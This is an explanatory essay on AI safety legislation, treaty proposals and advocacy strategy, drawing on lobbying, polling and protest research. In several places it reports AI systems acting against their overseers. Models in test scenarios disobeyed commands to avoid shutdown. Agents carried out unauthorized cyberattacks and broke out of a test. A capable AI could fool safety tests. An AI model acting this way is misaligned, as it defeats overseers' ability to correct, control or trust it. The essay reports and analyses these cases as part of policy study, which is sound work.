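# How AI safety laws and an international treaty are meant to reduce existential risk

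## The problem, the proposed remedy and the steps between them

AI safety laws require the companies that build advanced AI to test their systems, disclose what they find, protect the systems from theft or, in the strictest versions, not build some of them. Several advocacy groups campaign for such laws because they expect them to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of these groups also expect national laws to help lead to an international agreement. The laws apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to the few companies that build them. By early December 2026 a handful of US states had enacted such laws, while Congress had several bills before it but had passed none.

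### Why some people expect a catastrophe

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. The worry arises from how these systems are developed. Engineers train a model on data and test how it behaves, but they do not write its aims directly and cannot reliably identify them afterwards. If training left a very capable system with an aim its developers did not intend, the system would have a reason to resist correction or shutdown, since either would keep it from reaching that aim. It might succeed if it were better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.

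The fear is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, adds to the fear because AI could then advance faster than people can check it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is the most pessimistic. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

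People could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe even if the AI never acted against its users. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of a Washington lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, gives the example of a terrorist who has an AI model design a biological weapon and then orders the genetic material from a laboratory that never asks who the customer is. A government could also use AI for surveillance and indoctrination so thorough that nobody could ever remove that government from power, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Legislators accept misuse as a risk more readily than loss of control. A bill that Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues developed in 2024 dealt with AI and weapons of mass destruction but, Green-Lowe complains, did not cover systems whose aims diverge from human ones.

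In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, refers to repeated warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited computer scientist alive.

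Other well-informed people think this picture is wrong. Yann LeCun, a leading computer scientist, argues that a superintelligent machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody programmed one in. Anthropic's researchers reported in June 2025 that models in some test scenarios disobeyed direct commands in order to avoid shutdown or replacement. This seems to conflict with LeCun's argument, but a staged scenario is weak evidence of how a system with real power would behave. Some sceptics said in 2023 that human-level AI was too far off to worry about, and that objection has held up less well than LeCun's. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models that solve complex problems on their own and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, the best known being the breach of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.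 The damage so far has been far below catastrophe. The law firm Baker Botts noted in November 2026 that the incidents the leading laboratories had disclosed involved neither widespread deaths nor a billion dollars in losses.

### The race argument

Even if company leaders believe some of this, competition discourages them from slowing down. Suppose two developers are close to releasing rival models, and each finds a fault that would take three months to fix. A developer that waits alone loses customers, investors and perhaps staff to the other. Its delay also does very little for safety, since the rival releases its faulty model anyway. Both might prefer that both wait, but neither can risk being the only one to do so.

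Green-Lowe calls this a race to the bottom, and thinks voluntary standards cannot stop it because a single holdout could still release something reckless. He also doubts that companies would keep their promises even if they all made them. His example fits this prediction, though a single case is weak evidence. He writes that OpenAI broke its pledge to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research, and that although many safety researchers quit, the company's fundraising and its recruitment of other researchers did not appear to suffer.

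If a rule binds every competitor, both developers in the example must fix the fault before release. Neither loses ground to the other by doing so, and the three months hurt each of them much less. This would also explain why some company leaders ask governments for supervision that they could in principle impose on themselves. For the rule to work, somebody must be able to detect a breach, and the penalty must outweigh what a company gains by cheating. A law that fails either test is in effect a voluntary promise. The rule must also reach the rivals who matter. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (Dickens, 2026), an essay by a writer who favours a global ban on superintelligence, argues that American companies' main rivals are mostly other American companies. If he is right, a purely national law could relieve much of the competitive pressure.

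### From a campaign to lower risk

A theory of change is a stated chain of causes by which campaign planners expect an activity to produce its intended result. The theory of change behind AI safety lobbying involves statutes, regulations and treaties. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a detailed binding rule that an agency makes under a statute. For example, a statute might require safety audits, and a regulation might specify who may carry them out and what they must examine. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Its duties fall on governments, which usually need domestic laws to make companies comply.

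AI safety laws are meant to reduce existential risk in several steps. Advocates persuade legislators that the risk deserves a law, and a majority votes for one. An agency or a court then enforces it, and developers change how they build and release their models, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

The Center for AI Policy's model bill for Congress shows how the later steps could work. Some developers already hire outside evaluators to look for catastrophic risks. Green-Lowe writes that because no law requires these audits, the evaluators have little bargaining power, and companies often give them an early version of the model and too little time. The model bill would make audits compulsory and set up a small government office that could block a release if it was not satisfied with the audit. Developers would then have a commercial reason to fix the faults auditors found, because ignoring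 them could delay a launch. Green-Lowe expects such a law to catch many of the flaws most likely to cause accidental disasters in the next few years, but concedes that it could neither guarantee safety nor permanently keep developers from deploying superintelligence.

Any step can fail even if the others succeed. Three congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills, but none of the bills passed. Green-Lowe, who used to litigate product safety cases, says that outlawing conduct does not by itself stop it. Dickens trusts the last step least, because an AI capable of killing everyone could also fool the safety tests, so a developer could fully comply with a testing law and still release it.

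Dickens still supports weak laws, mainly for what they might lead to. Whistleblower protection and compulsory publication of test results make the public more likely to hear of a warning shot, an alarming incident short of catastrophe that could change what governments are willing to do. Through monitoring, regulators learn who can build advanced AI, which they must know before they can restrict it. Dickens argues that a modest law could in this way produce the information and political will for a stricter one. He looked for evidence that weak regulation leads to strong regulation and found examples where it did and where it didn't. He allows that a first law might instead leave legislators feeling they have done enough.

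### From national law to an international agreement

Opponents of national laws argue that even a statute that slows every American developer equally would slow America while Chinese developers carry on. Green-Lowe answers that the Center's bill would widen the American lead, because its security requirements for the largest data centres would slow the flow of technology to China. He also thinks it very unlikely that an extra three weeks of testing would decide who wins the race. His answer is fair for a law that delays developers by weeks, but it does not work for one that stops them outright, so groups that want a halt or a ban tie it to an international agreement.

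In the second branch of the theory, national laws help bring about that agreement, though supporters differ on how. Green-Lowe argues that negotiations will go more easily once the United States has shown at home that it takes the danger seriously. He adds that the government has no list of the country's data centres and too few experts to analyse one, so a decision to halt development would take months to carry out. A domestic law could build that capacity beforehand. MIRI's sketch of how the United States and China might reach a treaty also begins with domestic measures. Each country first tracks AI chips and research within its own borders, and only later do the two negotiate limits on training that each can check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* treats a national law as a model for other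 countries. The experts it convened thought a well-designed British law could shape what other countries do, because there were still relatively few such laws.

Some supporters of a treaty don't think national law has to come first. The campaign group PauseAI argues in its *Theory of Change* that the race makes any country unlikely to pause by itself, and it wants politicians to open treaty talks directly. It also proposes putting pressure on the supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces them, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines TSMC uses, so a pause by any one of the three would stop the industry.

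### Who wants what

PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in 2023, seeks a global halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Irreplaceable, an American group with a similar demand, launched a seven-figure campaign in early December 2026. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good legislation.

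MIRI began in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its founder then concluded that such an AI would be hard to align with human values, and the institute spent most of the next two decades on that technical problem. It now says the effort failed and wants development to stop until somebody solves the problem. Its researchers set out the treaty they want in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They give misuse and geopolitical instability as reasons for it, as well as the danger of an AI with the wrong aims.

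ControlAI, a nonprofit active in Britain and the United States, campaigns against superintelligence in particular. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, restrict its precursors and start the country towards leading talks on an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the bill in Parliament as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban.

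The Center for AI Policy sought strong AI safety laws in the United States but did not call for a halt to AI development. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better if governments could enact and enforce one, but he saw nothing his group could do to bring it about. In 2025 he warned that the Center would have to close within thirty days unless it found new funding.

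Several AI companies back narrower federal rules. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make the largest developers submit to independent audits. This was the first time the company had supported such a federal mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of causing more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The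 bill would let development continue until a particular model looked dangerous, while MIRI's treaty would forbid training the most powerful models at all.

Opposing groups want lighter rules, or want federal law mainly to block state laws. Leading the Future, a funding network backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology figures, supports what NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes as light-touch federal regulation with more leeway for the industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a single national standard and preemption, which means federal law would override state law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group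 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that this estimate relies on the association's own assumptions.

President Trump prefers voluntary commitments. He regards the AI industry as vital to global competition and the stock market, and has encouraged it to police itself. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him whose main measures, such as internal and external safety auditors, are voluntary. One argument for this approach is that companies can write more sensible rules for themselves than legislators can. Dickens finds this hard to believe given the companies' record so far. The race argument gives another reason for doubt, because a company that keeps its word can still lose to one that does not. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord but have also backed federal bills. When the new Congress meets in January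 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses, it will have before it proposals for audits, incident reports, emergency shutdown and an outright ban. AP found no clear consensus on which of the core ideas could become law.

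## How advocates persuade legislators

A legislator has to introduce a safety law before a majority can vote for it, and most legislators are busy with other issues. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) lists limited bandwidth, competing demands, urgent requests and outside shocks among the reasons a problem never reaches a government's agenda. A catastrophe that might happen in a few years tends to get less attention than prices, health care and wars. Direct lobbying therefore starts well before anyone discusses a bill, with getting busy legislative offices to talk about AI at all.

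### Getting the meeting

ControlAI sends politicians cold emails and briefs the ones who answer. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, calls this a simple pipeline from attention to information. Volunteers work similarly. The experienced ones consulted for *Our current big stupid* keep answering an office's replies until it agrees to a meeting, then continue sending information and suggest particular motions, debates or votes.

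Advocates in Washington usually meet with aides rather than members of Congress. These meetings are still useful because aides advise members on which bills to support. *Cheat sheet*, a guide for volunteers, recommends trying new arguments on aides first, since they are candid about what works. The Center for AI Policy held half-hour meetings with congressional staff and tried to see the same people about once a quarter. It also ran happy hours and expert panels on subjects such as AI and music to reach staffers who had never heard of it. Green-Lowe says that aides who had read about the Center in the press were more willing to accept a meeting.

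Joshua Kalla and David Broockman showed in an experiment published in 2016 that congressional offices give visitors more access to senior people when they know the visitors are campaign donors. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The group told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Offices that knew about the donations offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for the rest. When other senior staff are included, the offices that knew offered such meetings three to four times as often.

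This result should carry over to AI lobbying, since the institution is the same and the request was ordinary. But Kalla and Broockman tested only whether donors got access, not whether they gained anything from the meetings. And if Green-Lowe is right that the Center routinely met with legislative directors and committee counsels, access in general was not its problem.

### Explaining the risk

Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe, or had never heard the argument put calmly enough to consider it. Telling them is a start, but facts alone may have little effect. *Evidence-based policymaking is not like evidence-based medicine* (Cairney and Oliver, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty, which better evidence can reduce, from ambiguity, which calls for persuasion. A legislator can accept everything an advocate says about AI's capabilities and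 still think of AI as a question about jobs, China, or pornography.

According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, one member at a House roundtable in April 2026 worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another about sexual images that use a real person's likeness. A third feared that a model with moral scruples might prevent American forces from using lethal force. These worries don't show that any of the members wanted a law against loss of control, and the last is a reason to want military AI with fewer restraints.

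Advocates disagree about how blunt to be. ControlAI talks about extinction from the first briefing. Others think that naming the worst risks will get them dismissed. The fullest criticism of this caution is *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank. It describes a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. CeSIA declined to sign the submission, which named no specific risk because its drafters hoped this would gain them access.

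He also had the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance searched for particular words, and "takeover" appeared in only one. Exact matching undercounts, but in a looser reading, about 7 per cent raised loss of control in some form and fewer than 1 per cent treated it as a threat to humanity's existence. He concedes that an advocate may sometimes do better not to raise catastrophic risk in a first meeting if the recommendation does not depend on it. But he worries that an official who adopts a rule without understanding the reason for it cannot defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

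### How far legislators have moved

The same essay describes the goal of these explanations as moving policymakers up a scale. At level 0, a policymaker knows that serious people think there is a big problem. At level 1, the policymaker is convinced that AI poses an existential risk, and at level 2, actively pushes for protection against it. Level 3 policymakers are champions, who keep pushing even when it requires sacrifice or leaves them isolated. The author says his median meeting with a senior policymaker starts below level 0, and he guesses that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums are still below level 0.

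He cites a count of forty current members of Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The count comes from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, and he places the statements at level 0 or 1. By his own count, roughly three members are at level 3. He appears to mean Senators Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders, each of whom has introduced a bill on the subject, and he says he may have forgotten others. He also warns readers to discount his argument because he runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy and would benefit if funders paid for more of it.

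The doubling time he gives does not match his counts. He writes that the forty are up from a handful in early 2023 and that the number doubles about every five and a half months. If the handful was five, reaching forty took three doublings, or one about every thirteen months. Growth may have been much faster recently, but the shorter figure is not a sound basis for extrapolation.

*What Washington says about AGI* uses a different method and finds a lower number, with roughly twenty members of Congress who seemed to take AGI seriously. Its author had one AI model search for every member's public statements on AI and a second model score them. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members. The author checked many quotations and found few errors, but calls the scores noisy. Some members are listed on little evidence. Representative Jill Tokuda, for example, is included because of very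 limited public statements, and the quotation given for her is a question she asked at a hearing. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* covers that hearing, where another member, Dusty Johnson, said the testimony had probably frightened much of the committee.

The list also shows a weakness in the four-level scale. About a third of the members on the list are there because they want to beat China to advanced AI. They understand that the technology could be enormously powerful and have concluded that America should hurry. An advocate who persuades an indifferent legislator to believe in AGI may therefore gain an opponent.

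The value of further briefings depends partly on why legislators do not act now. The CeSIA author thinks most of the few hundred people who matter have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and that advocates should therefore start one. Dean Ball, a policy writer who favours light regulation, replies that many officials abroad have heard about AGI and chosen to dismiss it, partly because they regard it as an American imperialist idea. Green-Lowe's experience with congressional staff supports the CeSIA author's view, at least up to 2025. That view has probably become less accurate since, because the incidents of 2026 received so much coverage.

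Even where ignorance is the problem, one conversation does little. The essay cites another study by Broockman and Kalla, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a barely noticeable amount. Its author infers that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. Voters are a poor guide to staff whose job is to form views on policy, so the figure is weak evidence about Congress. The advice to go back is still sensible, if only because aides change jobs.

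### From agreement to a sponsored bill

Even after persuading a legislator, advocates need a specific request. Green-Lowe thinks that if they can't tell Congress exactly what they want, Congress probably won't work it out. They might ask the member to write a letter, amend a bill or co-sponsor one, depending on how far the office is ready to go.

The most demanding request is to introduce a new law, and it helps to bring a draft. Drafting takes staff time and legal skill that an office may not want to use on an unfamiliar subject. Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework in September 2023 but, according to Green-Lowe, had not turned it into a bill by the spring of 2025. Mitt Romney and his colleagues took from April to December 2024 to turn two pages into legislation. The Center for AI Policy had a complete model bill by April 2024 and rewrote it a year later for a Republican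 Congress, relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* that ControlAI has also given a draft to congressional offices of both parties.

Editing someone else's bill is easier than introducing a new one. The three offices that took the Center's suggestions made changes that matter after a law passes, such as giving a safety office more power or making sure its officials stay financially independent.

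The bill then needs sponsors and supporters. Green-Lowe writes that most offices only want to support a bill that has a good chance of passing, so one of the most common questions he heard was what some other group thought of the proposal. Even an uncontroversial bill can therefore suffer if advocates don't speak up for it. For example, the Center was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act of 2024, which would have spent $5 million on helping laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are.

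Having sponsors from both parties also helps, because a bill with sponsors from only one party is likely to stall whenever the other controls the committee. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed together after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in 2026.

### Pressure from constituents

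Advocates also try to show legislators that voters care. This tactic has better experimental evidence behind it than most other lobbying tactics, though nearly all of that evidence comes from state legislatures.

Daniel Bergan published an early test in 2009. Supporters of a bill for smoke-free workplaces emailed randomly selected New Hampshire state legislators, and Bergan compared their votes with those of legislators the campaign did not contact. He reported that the emails had a substantial effect. In 2015, he and Richard Cole published a similar experiment in which constituents phoned randomly selected Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the probability that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage points.

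Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether information, rather than pressure, could change legislators' votes. They surveyed more than 10,000 New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. In their 2011 paper, they report that these members were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. Members whose districts disliked the proposal therefore had a reason to vote against it.

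A 12-point shift in Congress would be enough to pass many bills, but there are good reasons to expect a smaller one. New Hampshire has 400 state representatives with tiny districts and almost no staff, so even a few emails get noticed. Congressional offices have staff to process thousands of them. The anti-bullying bill also had no opponents spending tens of millions of dollars to stop it. Butler and Nickerson's finding may apply better to a new subject like AI, because members of Congress probably know little about what their districts think of a particular AI bill. But unlike most state legislators, they can commission polls. All these results apply most directly to state AI laws.

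By contrast, *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Michael Camp, Mia Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures that found no detectable effect. Calls from voters before a vote may work when a professional's visit does not, or the earlier results may have depended on a lucky choice of bills.

The experiments tested contact about only one bill in one legislature. *Our impact*, by the volunteer group Torchbearer Community, reports that users of its software, together with ControlAI, sent lawmakers 140,000 messages. Estimating the effect of those messages would require knowing which votes they concerned and how the recipients would have voted otherwise. The Center for AI Policy tried a more personal form of pressure in February 2025, when it brought teams from 14 universities to the Capitol to demonstrate AI risks to staff. Representative Bill Foster toured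 the exhibits for half an hour, but he was already among the best-informed members on the subject.

### Where bills die

Most bills in Congress die in committee, without a vote. After a member introduces a bill, the leadership refers it to one or more committees, whose chairs decide which bills get a hearing and which go to a vote. A chair can leave a bill off the schedule because they dislike it or because they have too many others to handle. Advocates keep lobbying at this stage because a sponsor can do little for a bill unless the chair makes time for it.

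A bill that clears committee can still fail. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved four AI bills that the Center for AI Policy hailed as a landmark package, but Congress passed none of them. The leaders of each chamber must schedule a debate, the Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 members to end one, and both chambers must then agree on the same text for the president to sign. Bills that don't get through all these steps within a two-year Congress lapse, so sponsors of the AI bills still pending in December 2026 will have to reintroduce them after 3 January.

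Green-Lowe blames the fate of the bills his Center edited on an unusually unproductive Congress. That is a fair excuse for one session, but stalemate is common. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 lobbying issues in Washington for their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. The researchers attribute this to a strong bias towards the status quo, since defenders can block a change by winning at any one stage.

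This study is the political science evidence most relevant to a federal AI bill, since it covers Washington and a broad range of subjects. Its 40 per cent success rate includes some campaigns by wealthy interests and some that sought less than a new statute. A law that imposes costs on some of the richest companies in the world should do worse than average, unless something unusual happens. The Center planned for that possibility, and Green-Lowe hoped that if a warning shot made Congress want a strong law, the staff who already asked for the Center's advice would ask again.

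Advocates can get around the obstacles by attaching a proposal to a bill that will pass anyway. Congress must pass a defence authorisation and its spending bills every year, and the Center submitted fifteen proposals for them after several offices invited it to. ControlAI took a similar approach in Britain, where *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits it with a cross-party amendment to a government bill in the Commons in March 2026. A private member's bill has to compete for scarce parliamentary time, whereas an amendment uses the time given to the government's bill. The government can still use its majority to vote the amendment down.

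### Meetings, signatures and influence

The Center for AI Policy, which averaged about six staff, reported 406 congressional meetings in under two years. That is impressive for such a small group, but it is only about fifty meetings a quarter in a Congress of 535 members. The Center also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases, but none of this changed the law. It shut down after failing to get the funding it asked for in 2025, which ended the regular contact with congressional staff that its strategy depended on. The CeSIA author thought the Center's numbers were impressive and does not know why funders turned it down.

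ControlAI is larger and still growing. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices briefed by March 2026. ControlAI now claims to have briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. That figure does not separate members from staff.

The British campaign has produced more results. By February 2026, Alfour writes, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. That is roughly three in four, which is evidence against the fear that lawmakers would ridicule advocates for talking about extinction. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are likely to be more sympathetic than their colleagues, and backbenchers risk little by signing. Some of the supporters may also have no vote at Westminster. Just under a third of the first 70 or so lawmakers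 whom García Martínez describes briefing in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares ControlAI's recruitment of parliamentarians with that of eight other British campaigns, taking into account staff and the advantages each had at launch. This is a reasonable way to judge whether ControlAI is good at recruiting, but a weaker guide to whether recruits produce laws. For example, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, one of the comparison campaigns, led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, while another, Zero Hour, signed up well over a hundred MPs for a climate and nature bill that stalled in the Commons in January 2025.

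The evidence of influence is better when someone can trace an action to the advocates. ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where its own staff testified. In Washington, Representative Tom Kean Jr. wrote to AI company heads about their security commitments in language that resembled the Center's questionnaire for candidates. The three sets of accepted edits are even stronger evidence, because the offices changed what their bills would do. But outsiders cannot check them, because Green-Lowe could not name the offices without breaking Washington etiquette. All of these examples come from the groups' own accounts, and the results fall well short of an enacted law.

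Events in September 2026 make the credit harder to assign, because one resignation seems to have won support within a week that hundreds of briefings had not. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the industry was racing ahead irresponsibly. Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from company staff, and that it included comments from lawmakers who do not often join these debates. Miotti writes that within three days, more than 70 British parliamentarians publicly asked the prime minister to adopt ControlAI's bill.

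Yet the briefings probably helped speed up the British response, since ControlAI had a bill ready and a list of lawmakers to call. The 70 are fewer than the 112 who had already endorsed its broader campaign, so they may include few or no new supporters. The resignation may mainly have led lawmakers who were already sympathetic to demand something more specific.

### Industry's access

Companies meet with officials more often than advocates do. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, according to figures cited in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Industry had 84 of these meetings, including ten with Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one. The Observatory also estimates that the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists worked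 on the EU's digital laws in 2025, when the European Parliament had 720 members.

The CeSIA author estimates that about 500 people worldwide work on AI safety governance, and that perhaps a fifth of them do advocacy. For the United States, he uses Green-Lowe's figure of 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Both men run or ran advocacy groups and want funders to correct the imbalance, so their estimates may overstate it, but nobody disputes that companies can afford far more lobbyists than advocacy groups can.

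Meetings and money do not settle the outcome, however. The Commission was negotiating the AI Act in 2023, and despite all those industry meetings, the final law put duties on the developers of the most capable models. Baumgartner and his colleagues found that resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and failed campaigns. Rich interests often face other rich interests, and existing policy is hard for either side to change. The technology industry met this difficulty in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

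The same bias helps companies when their goal is just to block a law. A developer opposed to mandatory audits needs only one reluctant committee chair, and its better access to legislators is most useful for finding one. But companies do not all want the same thing. OpenAI's support for parts of the FRONTIER Act gave the bill's sponsors a good answer to the question Green-Lowe kept hearing from congressional staff.

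## Public opinion, protest, elections and crises

Advocacy groups can lobby legislators directly, and they can also try to make them worry about voters. A member of Congress who expects voters to punish an unpopular decision may change position to avoid losing their seat. Voters can also replace the member or, in many American states, pass a law themselves through a ballot measure.

All of this depends on how much people care, as well as on what they think. Polls in early 2013 found that about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on all gun buyers. That April, a proposal to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents were a small minority of the public, but senators knew that many of them would choose a candidate based on guns alone.

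Political scientists disagree about how much ordinary opinion affects American policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect once they allowed for the views of the affluent and of organised interests. Critics reply that the middle class and the rich agree on most questions, which makes it hard to tell whose views counted. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) is more encouraging for advocates. He argues that companies usually win on technical subjects that few voters follow, but lose much of their advantage once a subject becomes prominent. AI safety received little public attention until recently, so advocates have good reason to want it to become more prominent.

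### What people tell pollsters

Polls find widespread unease about AI. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* surveyed 2,000 people in the UK in April 2026. Forty-eight per cent agreed that they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, 41 per cent that they were afraid of AI, and only 24 per cent that it was positive for humanity. But 43 per cent agreed that they would use AI in future, while 26 per cent disagreed. *UK Compass*, a less well documented survey of 2,774 British adults, found that 69 per cent were concerned about AI's future and 65 per cent said it was moving too fast.

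Americans gave similar answers. A Gallup poll in 2025 found that 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, reported the same year that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

The Gallup question is more informative than a plain question about safety because it includes a drawback, slower AI. But that is hardly a drawback for people who would rather avoid AI. The majority might well be smaller if the question set safety rules against higher prices or against China taking the lead.

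Pollsters can also prompt a worry that people would not have raised themselves. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked people in the UK to name, without a list, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9 per cent mentioned AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change, 42 per cent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction and 37 per cent for pandemics. The figure for AI has probably risen since 2024, but it is still a better guide than the prompted polls to how many people already had the danger in mind.

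Legislators may hear from very few of the people who worry about AI. Surveys in Australia found that about four in five people were concerned about AI's harms, but a politician's staff there told a PauseAI volunteer at a first meeting that no constituent had ever raised the subject.

### Which harms move people to act

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tried to measure the gap between worry and action. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a plan to show different people different AI harms and see what they would do, including whether they would sign a petition. In March 2026 the group published a trial of this kind with 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered their plan in advance. They assigned the harms at random, so differences between the groups should come from what people read rather than from who they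 were.

Extinction motivated people to act less than any other harm in the trial. It scored 14 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 38 for damage to human relationships, 58 for job losses and 100 for environmental damage, the top-scoring harm. The scores only compare the harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, a high rate even allowing for how easy it is to sign something at the end of a survey.

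The AI harms that worry people most do not seem to be the ones they are most likely to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) report that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in Social Change Lab's research. The network infers that warfare is the issue most likely to start a protest movement, but this holds only if the most worrying harm is also the most mobilising. People may be terrified of autonomous weapons and not know what to do about them, whereas they can go to a planning meeting about a data centre.

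An earlier American and European project found a similar result about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) describe a test with 1,063 respondents in which messages about jobs and children moved people most and messages about existential risk moved them least. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate compounding growth, and can't relate extinction to anything in their own lives. The explanation about growth would apply to AI in particular, because a system that seems harmless this year may improve very quickly.

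Both experiments measured what people did just after reading a short text, so they cannot show how people respond to hearing about extinction repeatedly from friends and the news. The British trial also took place before AI agents broke into a real company. Nor do the results show that advocates should stop discussing extinction with legislators, an approach that won ControlAI more than a hundred British supporters. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about AI's present harms.

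The larger difficulty is that the message that attracts the most supporters may not build support for a law that reduces existential risk. Someone who signs a petition because data centres use too much water wants a law about water, and that law could satisfy them completely without making any frontier model safer.

### What protests achieve

The best evidence that protests change votes comes from a study of rain at Tea Party rallies. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and three colleagues compared places where it rained that day with places that had a similar chance of rain but stayed dry. Rain on one day in April keeps people at home but should have no other effect on an election eighteen months later, so any later difference between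 the places probably comes from the size of the rally.

Where it stayed dry, the local movement became stronger and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterms. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. Each extra protester brought the Republicans several extra votes, which suggests that protesters went home and persuaded others.

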